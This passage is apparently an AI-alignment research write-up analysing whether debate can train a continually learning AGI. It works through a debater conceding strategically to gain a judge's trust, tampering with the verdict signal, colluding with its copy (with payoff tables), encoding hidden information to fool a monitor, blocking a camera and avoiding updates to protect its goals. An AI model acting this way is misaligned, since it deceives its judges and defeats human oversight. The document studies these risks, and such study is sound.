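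In debate, the opponent also learns and may work out how to expose the tactic, which would push the 75% down, perhaps below 70%. A critic did help in this way in the mathematics experiment by Kenton and colleagues, but that experiment covered only one kind of problem, and the training had a fixed end.

### Tactics that span several debates

When an ordinary training episode ends with the verdict, the program sets V(x′), the value of the next state, to zero. In an agent that keeps learning, another thought follows the verdict and has a value too, so the agent can gain from losing the debate if that thought is valuable enough.

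Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and the agent graciously concedes a debate it could have won. The judge then trusts it more, and it wins 85% of its next six debates instead of 70%. Each of those six is worth 0.7 on average, so they add up to 4.2, or 3.2 after subtracting 1 for the concession. Arguing all seven debates as usual would have brought in 2.8. The update rule would therefore reinforce the concession, and no single verdict would look wrong. An agent could gain in the same way by getting a judge used to a convenient definition or a low standard of evidence in a debate where little is at stake.

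Byrnes's version of the rule makes this less direct. If value predicts only the next hard reward, the concession scores −1, because the prediction stops at that debate's verdict and leaves out later wins. But the concept "keeping this judge's trust" may stay active through all six of the later debates, and each win would raise its value. The planner could then arrive at the concession by foreseeing that it would keep the judge's trust, which the agent has learned to value. The choice between the two rules therefore affects how the agent learns the tactic more than whether it learns it.

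### A judge who falls behind

A judge's measured accuracy applies to the debater as it was when the accuracy was measured. With a language model, developers can hold the debater fixed while they test and retrain the judge, then let the debater learn again. A brain-like AGI keeps learning between verdicts, even when it isn't debating. A week of reading about psychology or selling insurance could make it more persuasive, and its debate record wouldn't show the change until it debated again.

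The experiments provide little evidence on this. Nobody in the study by Carro and colleagues faced a debater who had studied them for months. The debaters that Kenton and colleagues trained against an unchanging judge are closer to that case, but they improved only by debating.

Developers could pause the agent while they retest the judge, but they would face the commercial pressure against pausing that worries Byrnes. They would also still need new questions that have known answers and are at or near the limit of the agent's ability. Such questions get scarcer as the agent improves.

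### Competition from other rewards

The agent also gets reward for other things, such as finishing its work, so how much a debate win matters depends on what else is at stake. Suppose a win earns a reward of 1 and releasing the software earns 20. In a debate about whether the release is safe, the agent gains 21 if it wins and loses 1 if it is defeated. A reward of 1 for an honest concession would give it almost no incentive to concede. If debates brought far more reward than work did, the agent would have a reason to neglect its job and start debates that it could easily win.

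Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, considers the same kind of balance for a reward based on human sympathy. A very strong reward would overwhelm every other motive and a very weak one would do nothing, so some range in between should have a real effect without taking over. He grants that this doesn't establish where the range is. For debate, the right weight would also vary with the subject, since only some questions affect the agent's other rewards.

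Shared rewards are a further problem, because the theory of debate requires one player's gain to be the other's loss. If both players also earn 0.5 when a debate ends early, both benefit from ending it early, whatever the truth is. Designers can leave such rewards out of an ordinary training run, but a working agent needs rewards for things other than debate, and some of them will probably favour both sides at once.

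### Whether to keep updating

One response to these problems is to train the agent on verdicts for a while and then stop. In his 2026 notes, Byrnes explains why neither continuing nor stopping is satisfactory, and calls this "the visceral reaction updating dilemma". The dilemma applies to any system that labels things as good or bad, or honest or dishonest, and to every Thought Assessor. Using verdicts as labels for one predictor therefore doesn't avoid it if the prediction influences what the agent does.

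If the verdicts keep updating the agent, Goodhart's law applies: a measure that is optimised hard enough stops measuring what it was meant to. The agent's desires fit the verdicts more and more closely, including the verdicts that are wrong. Wrong verdicts also become more common as the agent invents technologies and arguments unlike those the judge could assess reliably.

If the updates stop, the agent's desires stay fixed while its world model goes on changing. A predictor of misleading arguments takes its input from the agent's concepts, which are bundles of associations that shift as the agent learns. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes asks whether deconverting an unhappy religious fundamentalist would count as helping them. Only some of the associations of "helpful" fit. A person would think it over and consult their feelings again. An agent with frozen updates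 has no verdict to consult, and Byrnes can't say what it would do. It might choose almost at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. He thinks hard thinking about philosophy could shift the agent's concepts badly enough to cause this, even if it encountered nothing new in the world.

Byrnes has also considered blocking only some updates, and he suggests that human compassion works this way. People learn how others feel when those others are present, and the learning rate drops to zero when they are absent, so people don't unlearn compassion towards friends who are out of sight. For debate, the steering code could let a verdict update the agent only when the judge had checked the decisive evidence, for example by running the program in dispute. Misleading arguments that win on uncheckable claims would then go unrewarded. But the agent would have to extend what it learned from checkable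 disputes to all the others, where people most want help and where nothing would later correct it. The drift in its concepts would also do the most damage in those disputes.

Developers may not have the final say on whether updates continue. Byrnes avoids cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted, and an agent could likewise avoid debates it expects to change its desires. He thinks an AGI with goals for the distant future would want to protect them in this way by default, though not inevitably. Whether such protection is good depends on what the agent wants by then.

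Byrnes finds both sides of the dilemma intuitively unacceptable. If he had to choose, he would mostly keep updating, since people already live that way, and he hopes that an AGI with good values would use its foresight to preserve them. The comparison with people gives only limited support to debate, because people correct one another as rough equals. In an imaginary argument between an optimist and a pessimist in the same notes, the pessimist doubts that social approval could restrain an agent far more powerful than the people giving it. A debate judge whom the agent outgrows is in much the same position as those people. Byrnes ends up thinking that some motives might survive such an imbalance, but only in certain setups.

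### Shortening the horizon

If the trouble comes from the agent pursuing reward across debates, developers could train it to ignore later rewards. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a method of this kind at Google DeepMind, called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). Filan (2025), who interviewed David Lindner, one of its designers, describes it as optimising actions myopically against a human's sense of whether they are generally good.

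Ordinary reinforcement learning picks the action that maximises r + V(x′), the immediate reward plus the value of everything that follows. MONA instead maximises r + A, where A is the overseer's approval, a judgement of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing what happens. Training therefore gives the agent no credit for a plan whose benefits the overseer can't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues prove that such an agent has no incentive to influence later rewards, but it does have an incentive to influence its current approval.

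They tested this on three tasks where an agent could cheat by combining two or more steps. In one, a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the rewritten text. The experimenters set up the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

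The ordinary agent learned to hide information about an applicant's nationality in its tone. It described the same finances more critically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, then used that tone to make its decision. The monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 1. When the experimenters switched only the nationalities, the ordinary agent's performance dropped sharply, while the MONA agent's hardly changed. The MONA agent scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

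In a second task, the model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training produced correct but trivial tests, which bad programs could pass. Training with MONA earned less measured reward but produced better programs, as judged by tests the model hadn't seen. The third task was a simple grid in which an agent earned 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 per move. A camera was supposed to end the game after one box. With a long enough horizon, the ordinary agent learned to block the camera with one box so that it could push both into the hole, which the MONA agent didn't do.

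Approval must not depend on results. In a variant of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on what happened when a frozen copy of a model made the decision. The agent was still myopic, but it went back to encoding nationality in its tone, because the frozen model responded to that tone. So for a brain-like AGI, shortening the horizon of the debate reward would not be enough. If the agent also earned 20 for getting software released, it would have a reason to manipulate the judge, however short the horizon on the verdict.

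Debate and MONA otherwise fit together fairly well. Two players could argue about a proposed action before the agent takes it, and the verdict would be the approval. Farquhar and colleagues recommend combining MONA with methods that improve the overseer's judgement, because MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. They also consider having a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, give the approval, but warn that the wrong question could lead it to reward cheating. Traders asked to forecast the score might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict a high score, and so reward the trick. A debate about whether a plan will succeed could go wrong in the same way, so the judge should decide whether the plan is a good one.

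### Finding an episode in a continuous life

MONA requires designers to choose a step and count only the rewards within it. Farquhar and colleagues advise making the step as large as overseers can accurately evaluate, such as one turn of a conversation. A brain-like AGI has no obvious equivalent of such a step.

A single thought is too small a unit for a debate to judge. At three thoughts a second, an agent has 86,400 of them in an eight-hour day, and a judge can't read most of them. Even judging only outward actions would take a lot of computation. A reader of *MONA* on the forum LessWrong imagined training a general computer-using agent this way, over a trillion actions of about ten tokens each. The supervisor would write 10,000 tokens of reasoning about each action, a thousand times as much text as the agent.

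Treating a whole debate as one episode looks more promising. If the program sets V(x′) to zero at the verdict, as ordinary episodic training does, the concession described earlier is worth −1 and the agent has no reason to make it. The misleading argument is still worth more than the honest one, 0.5 against 0.4, because that problem arises within a single debate. Learning may also carry over between debates, because the idea "keeping this judge's trust" can be active both before and after a verdict and gain value from each win separately. Setting V(x′) to zero would not prevent this. Restoring the agent from a snapshot after each debate would, but it would also erase everything the agent had learned since the snapshot.

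A longer unit, such as a project lasting several weeks, would let the agent learn more from results but also give it more opportunity to cheat. Farquhar and colleagues describe a compromise that counts rewards over the next few steps and relies on approval for the rest. In the grid task, longer horizons generally improved performance but made the agent more likely to block the camera. When they added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, so with a less accurate judge, developers have to accept more risk of cheating to get an agent that can do the task.

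Even a well-chosen boundary limits only what training rewards. An agent that already cares about the future can plan across the boundary, and Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA doesn't rule this out. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes argues that an AGI without desires about the future would be too ineffective to count as AGI. Farquhar and colleagues accept some loss of ability. They say that MONA would struggle to learn moves whose merit experts can't see at the time, such as AlphaGo's "Move 37" against Lee Sedol. They don't recommend the method for current systems.

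Byrnes treats MONA as a new name for an older idea, process-based supervision. In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, he lists confining the AI while it is "thinking" as one of the ingredients that make the idea work. A language model can think in a sealed session and then wait for approval, but a brain-like AGI thinks and learns whenever it is running, including while it waits for the judge.

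## Would an agent rewarded for winning debates want to be right or only to win?

To win a debate, a brain-like AGI could consider any plan that its world model allows, including honest arguments, misleading arguments, and plans that involve no argument at all. In a 2021 survey of possible ways to control AGI, Byrnes predicted that rewarding an agent for winning debates would probably make it want to win "by any means necessary", including by interfering with the judge or the opponent. He warned readers that his judgement was especially unreliable here, and he later withdrew one version of the argument. He still thinks that ruthless players would subvert the debate.

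### Why it might try anything that works

Byrnes's objection depends on four premises.

1. The agent comes to want whatever has led to reward. If favourable verdicts bring reward, it will value some aspect of winning.
2. It can plan its way to what it wants by routes it has never tried.
3. A win brings the same reward however the agent gets it.
4. Designers can't rely on the opponent to prevent cheating.

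The first two premises are part of what Byrnes means by a brain-like AGI. In *Reward button alignment* (2025), he illustrates the second with the Moon landings. People wanted to go to the Moon because they expected status or job security from it, and then they worked out how. They didn't have to reach the Moon millions of times first. Similarly, a debater could think of tampering with the judge and expect a reward for it without ever having been rewarded for tampering.

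Designers could try to make the third premise false by punishing cheats. Suppose, as before, that a win is worth 1 and arguing honestly is worth 0.4 on average. If the penalty for getting caught tampering is 10, tampering has a higher expected reward than honesty only when the agent is about 95% sure of success. With a penalty of 100, it has to be 99.4% sure. But successful tampering might also secure later debates. If it guaranteed 100 wins in a row, and getting caught carried a penalty of 100 and ended the series, the agent would need only a 70% chance of success. A penalty therefore mostly makes the agent wait for a better plan, which is what Byrnes expects a ruthless AGI that fears getting caught to do.

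On the fourth premise, supporters of debate hope that two equally capable players will keep each other in check. Byrnes gives three reasons for doubt. Each player keeps learning and having new ideas, so one may carry out a plan that surprises the other. In computer security, as far as he can tell, attackers have always had the advantage over defenders. And the players' motives may not be exactly opposed, in which case they might cooperate against the judge. An opponent may still help, because two copies of one agent start with the same abilities, so what occurs to one may well occur to the other, though perhaps too late.

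METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents involved in the Hugging Face incident, which happened during a test, seemed to be looking for information about how the test's scorer worked. These agents were language models and weren't debating, so the incident is weak evidence of how often a brain-like debater would do something similar.

### Four ways of trying to win

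Byrnes later discussed the objection online with Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher. He first argued that debaters who planned how to win would very likely think of subverting the game, and that debaters who didn't plan wouldn't be capable enough to do anything that mattered much. Shah replied that people are very capable, yet they don't try so hard to win that they would take over the world to do it. Byrnes then agreed that his two possibilities weren't the only ones. He still held that a sufficiently capable AI has to be trying to do something, but he accepted that it could be trying to win while following the spirit of the rules.

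Rob Bensinger, who also took part, described four ways someone might respond in a televised gun control debate when their opponent says that guns don't kill people, people do.

1. They have heard the slogan a thousand times, and they blurt out that it's nonsense.
2. They remember the $1,000 prize and that the judge leans conservative, then look for a reply that would persuade such a judge.
3. They realise that the broadcast is worth more to them than the prize, and think about hijacking it to advertise their business or making a deal with their opponent.
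4. They ignore the debate, because they are busy building a vast array of solar collectors around the Sun to make the future better.

Bensinger argued that the last three lie on a continuum. In all three, the person searches for a way to get what they want, but in each successive case they consider a wider range of strategies and search more effectively. Shah agreed about the continuum but thought an AI might improve mostly by searching more skilfully within a narrow range, as a chess player can improve for years without considering bribing the arbiter.

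Shah described a future in which developers scale up debate with no extra safeguards, and it happens to work. The AIs try in the second way but not the fourth, and they become good enough to solve alignment or help set up stable regulation of AI before they start trying in the fourth way. Shah didn't recommend this, and called it a story in which humanity takes a huge risk and survives anyway. He said only that he knew of nothing that ruled it out. Another participant objected that people already try in the second way and can't do such work, so an AI that could do it must be searching more widely. Shah answered that the extra ability might come from a more efficient search.

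Keeping the search narrow would be harder in a brain-like AGI than in a system that only debates, because a brain-like AGI uses one world model for everything it does. If it maintains its company's servers in the morning and debates in the afternoon, it still knows how the server recording the verdicts works. Byrnes wrote in 2021 that he would like to be able to build an AGI that reliably never thinks about a certain kind of thing, but didn't know how.

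### What the probabilities refer to

Shah asked why destructive motives should be the likely result, when people don't usually develop them. Byrnes answered that people also have innate social rewards, which he thinks give them motives such as caring about others and wanting to fit in. People are indifferent to anything unconnected to their rewards, such as whether the pebbles on a pavement lie an even or an odd number of centimetres apart. He could see no reason why an agent under plain debate training would care about taking over the world, except as a means to something else. The agent would value some aspect of winning, though he couldn't predict which, and he thought it more than 50% likely that it could get more of that by taking power. He said he might go above 80% or 90% before he would have to admit that he didn't really know.

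Shah said a 50% chance of doom in his own story seemed plausible and that his own estimate might be 30%, though it was "very unstable". He didn't think the two of them disagreed much.

Byrnes was estimating how likely the agent is to have a destructive motive, while Shah was estimating how likely the whole story is to end in disaster. Shah's estimate also depends on whether the AI does its useful work before it can act on such a motive, and he said that this period of useful but limited ability was part of his objection. He pointed out that with unlimited computing power, developers could just run AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans over every possible computable world, and everyone would die immediately. Someone could agree with both estimates. If the motive were destructive 80% of the time, and the AI managed to act on it in three of every eight such cases, the chance of disaster would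 be 30%.

Both men were guessing, and neither claimed to have data. The useful period is also harder to rely on with an agent that learns throughout its life, because an agent that was safe to question last month may have become more capable since.

### Being right and being believed

Even a debater that never tampers with the judge may want only to win. The verdict depends on what the judge noticed, so a debater can win or lose whether it is right or wrong.

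| The agent's claim | The judge's conclusion | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True | True | +1 |
| False | False | −1 |
| False | True | +1 |
| True | False | −1 |

In all four rows, the reward matches whether the judge believed the agent, but it matches whether the agent was right only in the first two. Suppose the judge is right in 88% of 1,000 debates. An agent that expected reward for being right would mispredict its reward in 120 of them, while one that expected reward for being believed would always predict it correctly. The value function learns to predict reward, so training pushes it towards predicting reward for being believed.

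Byrnes describes the same problem in his work on controlling an AGI's motives. If programmers let the agent act and then label what it did, they have no good way to distinguish "the AGI said something dishonest" from "the AGI got caught saying something dishonest". They could instead show it labelled videos of other people, such as Alice deceiving Bob. But the agent might then learn to dislike deception by anyone, and Byrnes thinks an AGI with strong feelings about how people behave would be extremely dangerous. He wants it to dislike being deceptive itself, but doesn't know how to achieve this, which he calls the first-person problem. A debate verdict is about the agent's own speech, so it avoids the first-person problem, but it can punish only the lies that the judge catches.

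In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes says that an agent would probably learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest. How honest a speaker seems affects what the listener does next, and a brain-like AGI is always learning to predict what happens next.

A wish to win also changes which arguments the agent looks for. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of such schemes, argues that people can recognise good arguments only until the search for bad ones becomes too intense. In his simplest model, an argument's apparent quality is its true quality plus an error, both drawn from bell curves centred on zero. If the error has ten times the variance of the true quality, an argument that scores 3.3 has, on average, a true quality of only 0.3 and an error of 3. An opponent who exposes mistakes could reduce the error. If the two variances were equal, an argument with the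 same score would have, on average, 1.65 of each. In reply, one supporter of debate agreed that a strong enough search would eventually defeat the judge, but hoped that debate would work for long enough to help find a better method.

### Rewards that depend only on behaviour

Byrnes calls a reward function behaviourist if it depends only on outward behaviour and the state of the world. A reward based on a debate verdict is behaviourist, because the judge sees only the speeches. He believes human social rewards are not behaviourist, because they depend partly on what a person is thinking.

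He wrote an argument between an optimist and a pessimist about the effects of behaviourist rewards. The pessimist imagines a machine that gives someone a cookie whenever a wispy cloud passes. The person doesn't care about the clouds and would take cookies straight from the machine if they could. The optimist imagines an experimenter who secretly stimulates the reward system in someone's brain whenever they look at a wispy cloud. That person would come to like looking at wispy clouds, and wouldn't stop as soon as they learned about the stimulation.

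What the agent comes to want depends largely on whether it notices a distinct event just before the reward. In a debate, the announcement of the winner is such an event, so the agent could easily come to want the announcement itself. Designers might hide the announcement and deliver the reward silently. A reader of *Reward button alignment* raised Alex Turner's argument for something similar. If a hidden button rewards an agent for putting rubbish in a bin, the agent may come to value tidying up. When it later discovers the button, it would avoid pressing it, because doing so would change what it wants.

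Byrnes accepts that hidden rewards can work this way, but thinks the agent would still learn to value "seeming to complete the task". In a debate, a false claim that the judge accepts earns the same hidden reward as a true one. The loan-application agent that hid nationality in its tone is a small example of this kind of learning.

The pessimist also argues that the agent's honesty could wear away gradually. Suppose it is rewarded for saying what it believes. Eventually it says something it is only 95% sure of and gets the same reward, so it tries 90%. Never having a slightly less honest thought is much harder than avoiding cigarettes. Byrnes ended the exercise convinced that behaviourist rewards would make a brain-like AGI scheme, that is, pretend to cooperate while looking for a chance to escape control. His evidence is mainly comparisons with people, and he acknowledges that his optimist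 and pessimist share many assumptions that other researchers reject.

### If the agent does not want to win

Byrnes returned to debate in his 2026 notes, in another dialogue between an optimist and a pessimist. This one is about corrigibility, by which he means that an AGI wants to be a helpful assistant. The optimist points out that the usual objection to debate assumes ruthless players. An AGI that tended to flatter people but sincerely wanted to help them might leave the judge alone. The pessimist replies that an agent that wants the person to feel "seen and helped" isn't trying to win, so debate fails for a different reason.

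An agent that mainly wanted the judge to feel good might drop a correct objection that the judge disliked, or concede to avoid a quarrel. Its opponent would probably have the same motive, so neither would expose the error. The proofs about debate apply only to players who do their best to win.

An agent could want to win but still limit how it tries to, as a good barrister wants to win but refuses to bribe the judge. Byrnes's favourite option is an AGI that enjoys working out what is true and keeps disagreeing when it thinks someone is mistaken about something important. Such an agent would make an excellent debater. But its honesty would come from some other part of its training, and rewarding it for winning the judge's verdict could weaken that honesty whenever the judge was wrong.

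### What might restrain a debater

The best reply to Byrnes is that no sensible designer would use a debate reward alone. He allowed for this in his exchange with Shah and left open whether adding measures aimed directly at the agent's motives could bring the risk close to zero.

Designers could add a separate predictor of whether a plan is honest. Byrnes suggests that the steering code shouldn't simply sum the predictors' scores. If a plan scored −5 for honesty and +8 for winning, the total would be +3 and the agent would go ahead. A rule that rejects any plan scoring below zero for honesty would block it. But the honesty predictor also needs training labels, and if these come from debate verdicts, it will learn to predict whether dishonesty gets caught.

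Another reward might make the agent care about honesty for its own sake. *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* (2026) points out that someone who takes pride in being honest can dislike a plan to deceive a person they admire, even when they are sure it would succeed. So a capable mind can have such a motive, but nobody knows how to give it to an AGI reliably. One commenter worried that nothing would correct the agent if the approval it imagined drifted from what was good.

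A reader of Byrnes's 2026 notes proposed making AIs risk-averse, citing work by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley. An AI that preferred a small, certain payment to a gamble on seizing control would have little reason to rebel. Byrnes replied that the same preference could lead it to give advice people were sure to accept rather than honest advice they might reject. In a debate, such an agent might not interfere with the judge but still choose a misleading argument because it won more reliably. The reader answered that people could let a trustworthy AI act without it having to persuade them, but this doesn't apply to debate, where the AI has to persuade a judge.

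Opponents could help by reporting cheating, since exposing it would win them the debate. They would have to notice it in time, and the judge would have to be able to check the report. This should work best against crude or repeated tampering, less well against a new plan that succeeds the first time, and not at all if the two debaters cooperate.

Designers can also limit what the players can do. In OpenAI's description of the digit experiment, one player reveals the lower curve of a 5 to make it look like a 6, and the other answers with pixels from the top right. The players could only reveal pixels, so it didn't matter how badly either wanted to win. A brain-like AGI that could only send short messages to a judge would have fewer ways to cheat than one with internet access. But it could still try to manipulate the judge through those messages, and it would be of little use for the jobs that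 make AGI valuable. Byrnes thinks security measures could delay trouble but wouldn't hold against superintelligence.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), is the most developed case for training with debate. It combines debate with good human input, a solution to obfuscated arguments, and guarantees that training has explored enough possible behaviour. It then relies on continued training during use to keep the system honest, which suits a brain-like AGI better than a model with fixed weights.

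However, UK AISI claims that this would be enough only in low-stakes settings, where the system can make some errors without causing a disaster. Training on later debates can correct a debater that exaggerates, but not one whose first serious act of cheating gives it control of the judge. The guarantees about exploration would also be hard to obtain for an agent that avoids experiences it expects to change its desires.

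## Can a lifelong learner debate a copy of itself?

Debate works best between players of equal ability, because each has to find the other's mistakes and explain them to the judge. Arnesen and colleagues expect debates between better models to produce more accurate verdicts only if the models get better at refuting arguments as well as making them. Self-play provides an equal opponent with almost no extra work, because one policy (the mapping from inputs to outputs that training produces) argues both sides.

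A brain-like AGI changes from week to week, so its developers have to choose which version argues each side of the debate. They also have to decide what to do afterwards with what the two sides have learned.

In theory, the players don't need equal computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) shows that, under its protocol, the honest side can beat an opponent with far more, and the human judge needs to answer only a fixed number of questions, however long the disputed calculation is. But a gap in knowledge can do more harm than a gap in speed, because Bob can rerun Alice's calculation slowly but may not recognise an invented result in a field he has never studied.

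### Four possible opponents

The simplest option is to start two copies from one snapshot. They are perfectly matched at first and would probably stay closely matched during an hour-long debate. If they run for longer, developers can test the match with a method from Arnesen and colleagues, who had models debate each question twice and swap sides in between because some answers are easier to defend.

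Each copy learns from its own thoughts and its own reward, so after the verdict there are two slightly different agents. If the developers discard both, they get an answer from the debate but keep nothing the copies learned. If they always keep the winner, they delete every copy that learned that its argument had failed. With rewards of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the learned value of an argument that wins 60% of the time should settle at 0.2. In the surviving copies, that value would instead climb towards 1, as would the value of an argument that wins only 30% of the time, though more slowly. Keeping one copy at random avoids this bias but discards what the other learned.

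Developers could instead have the live agent debate an old snapshot. A brain-like AGI learns whenever it runs, so "freezing" the opponent means restoring it from the same file before each debate and deleting it afterwards. Only the live agent keeps what it learns, so there is nothing to merge, but the debates become more one-sided over time, partly because the snapshot knows nothing that happened after it was saved. If the live agent gained 100 points a month on the Elo scale used in chess, it would win 64% of its debates after one month, 76% after two and 85% after three. The developers could let the snapshot read about the subject before each debate, or replace it often with a newer one.

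One advantage of an old snapshot as an opponent is that it predates any bad motive the live agent has picked up since. Byrnes has raised the idea of storing old copies of an AGI and occasionally running them to veto important decisions, though he wasn't confident that it would work.

Two agents trained separately would know different things and would probably make different mistakes. Each could also keep what it learned from the debates without any merging. But they would require two full training runs, and their abilities might not stay equal. If one learned faster, the developers could slow it down or give the other more time to study, but either remedy would make the system less useful.

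The option that needs the fewest resources is to have one agent argue both sides in turn. Because it would remember what it learned in both roles, as Bob it would know exactly which weak point it had hoped to hide as Alice. That could make lies very easy to expose, if the agent wanted to expose them. But one side's reward of 1 and the other's −1 add up to zero, whatever the agent says. Ordinary self-play avoids this problem by rewarding each speech only for its own side's result. An agent that remembers both roles and plans across them would have no reason to argue either side well, and some reason to finish quickly.

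One side might also argue more persuasively than the other. In tests on subjective questions, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models argued more persuasively for positions they already held. An agent arguing both sides would then argue better for its existing opinion, which helps the judge when the opinion is right and misleads the judge when it is wrong. Two copies of one snapshot hold the same opinions, so the copy that has to argue against them is at a disadvantage.

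### Merging what two copies learned

Developers could try to keep the lessons of both copies by merging them. The simplest way is to average the two networks weight by weight, but this usually fails for networks trained separately, even when they do the same job.

For example, suppose two tiny networks each compute x − y with two internal units. In one network, unit 1 reads x and adds it to the output, while unit 2 reads y and subtracts it. In the other, the units are swapped. If we average the two networks' weights, each unit reads half of x plus half of y, and its output weight is the average of 1 and −1, which is zero, so the merged network outputs zero for every input.

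Researchers measure this damage as a loss barrier, where loss is a score for how wrong a network is. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, define it as

B(λ) = L(λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B) − [λL(θ_A) + (1 − λ)L(θ_B)]

where θ_A and θ_B are the two sets of weights, λ is A's share of the mixture, and L is the loss. If both networks have a loss of 3 and an equal mixture has a loss of 7, the barrier at that point is 4.

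Theus and colleagues lowered the barrier by rearranging the networks, without changing what they compute, before averaging them. Swapping the units back in the tiny network would be one such rearrangement. Transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, allow several others, including rotations of their internal signals. Using these, they found the first mixtures with little or no barrier between independently trained GPT-2 models, and between independently trained image models.

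In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) rearranged both networks towards each other instead of fitting one to the other. They report almost no barrier for language models with 160 million parameters and small barriers for models with billions. A large image model kept above 69% accuracy on a standard test at every mixture they tried.

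Two copies of one snapshot should be easier to merge than independently trained models, at least while the copies remain similar. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that averaging works much better for models tuned from a shared starting point than for models trained independently. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) describes earlier work in which networks branched from one partly trained network could almost always be averaged without a rise in loss.

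However, a barrier of zero means only that the merged network does as well as the average of the two. Suppose one copy studies law for a month and has a loss of 2 on law and 4 on medicine, while the other studies medicine and has the reverse. A merger with no barrier would have a loss of 3 on both subjects, so it would be worse than each copy at the subject that copy had studied. Averaging can sometimes beat both originals, as it has for variants of one model tuned with different settings, but those variants were all trained on the same task.

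Merging debaters is also difficult because the winner and loser learn opposite things from the verdict. Suppose both copies started out valuing "arguing before this judge" at zero. With a learning rate of 0.1, the winner now values it at 0.1 and the loser at −0.1, so averaging the two returns the value to zero. A line of argument that only the winner used would keep half its gain. None of these merging experiments used an agent with a separate world model and value function that kept learning after the merger.

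The developers could also keep one copy and have it read the other's speeches and notes. It would learn their contents as new information, as a lawyer does when reading the other side's files after a trial. This would also work for agents raised separately, but it would pass on only what the other debater could put into words.

### When both sides want the same signal

Byrnes's worry that a debater may surprise its opponent applies even to copies of one snapshot, once they have run for a while. Suppose the opponent has a 95% chance of thinking of any given trick in time. If a debater tries twenty unrelated tricks, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The proofs by Brown-Cohen and colleagues cover surprising messages, because the honest strategy wins against anything the opponent could send, but they don't cover an opponent that breaks into the judge's computer.

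Byrnes also fears that the debaters could cooperate against the judge. This could begin if both came to want the signal that indicates a win and didn't care whether the other one lost. They could then work together to corrupt the signal.

Suppose a win is worth 1 and a loss 0, so two evenly matched debaters each expect 0.5. If they tamper with the signal together, each gets 1. If only one tries, the other reports it and wins.

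| | Bob debates | Bob tampers |
|---|---|---|
| Alice debates | Alice 0.5, Bob 0.5 | Alice 1, Bob 0 |
| Alice tampers | Alice 0, Bob 1 | Alice 1, Bob 1 |

When at least one player debates, the rewards add up to 1, so anything Alice gains comes from Bob. When both tamper, the rewards add up to 2, and the game is no longer zero-sum. In a single debate, Bob still has no reason to tamper. If Alice tampers, he gets 1 whether he joins her or reports her, and if she doesn't, he gets 0.5 less by tampering.

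An agent that goes on debating has more to gain from tampering, because a corrupted signal can keep giving it reward in later debates. With ten debates left, each player gets 10 if they tamper together. If Bob reports Alice instead, he gets 1 now and expects 4.5 from the other nine. If he tries to tamper and she refuses, he loses only the present debate and expects 4.5 from the rest, compared with 5 for debating honestly throughout. Tampering has the higher expected reward if he thinks there is more than a 10% chance that Alice will join in. With n debates left, the chance has to exceed 1/n, so with a hundred debates left the threshold is only 1%.

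With ten debates left, a penalty of 100 for getting caught would raise the threshold from 10% to about 96%. But copies of one snapshot could be very sure of each other, because each can predict what the other will do by considering what it would do itself. Agents raised separately would have less basis for predicting each other.

Rewarding debaters for reporting tampering would remove the incentive more directly. With ten debates left, any bonus above 4.5 makes reporting Alice more rewarding than joining her. However, players who control the signal can set it higher than 1 and get more from tampering than from the bonus. If the developers plan to merge the two copies afterwards, one copy could tamper and the other report it, and the merged agent would have learned that the pair can earn a bonus this way.

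Designers could also use a signal that can name only one winner, but two debaters could still agree to take turns losing. Each would then average 0.5, the same as in an honest debate, without having to argue.

The proofs by Brown-Cohen and colleagues give no guarantees about a debate in which neither player is honest. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) acknowledges that its simple version of debate assumes the debaters actually argue against each other. Byrnes says only that the two debaters might want the same signal. If each wanted the judge to believe its own answer, they would still be opponents, and each would try to tamper with the other.

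### Mistakes that both copies share

Even copies that sincerely try to beat each other can miss the same mistakes. If the agent has a false belief about how a database handles errors, both copies have it. When Alice relies on that belief, Bob sees nothing wrong, so the judge hears no objection.

A small experiment with language models shows how this can happen. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) compared debate with a simple vote among three answers on 300 questions that took two to four steps of reasoning. It used Llama 3.1 8B, a small and by now old model. All three answers agreed on 127 questions, but only 52% of those were right before debate and 51% after. Debate turned 18 right answers into wrong ones and corrected 17. Over all 300 questions, debate did 3.4 percentage points better than the vote, but the gain came from questions on which the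 three answers all differed.

Stronger models can catch some of their own mistakes. In the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, the critics that helped judges were copies of the model that had proposed the solution. A copy can catch a slip it happened not to make, and checking a program is often easier than writing one. An error that both copies make every time is much harder for either to find.

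Psychologists have measured a version of this problem in people. Vul and Pashler (2008) showed that averaging two guesses from the same person is, on average, more accurate than using one. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014) replicated the effect in *Measuring the crowd within again*, both when people guessed again immediately and when they waited three weeks. The groups had 471 and 140 people, according to their *Corrigendum* (2015).

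The improvement from averaging depends on whether the guesses err in opposite directions. If the right answer is 100, guesses of 110 and 120 average 115, which is no better than picking one at random. Guesses of 110 and 80 average 95, which is closer than either.

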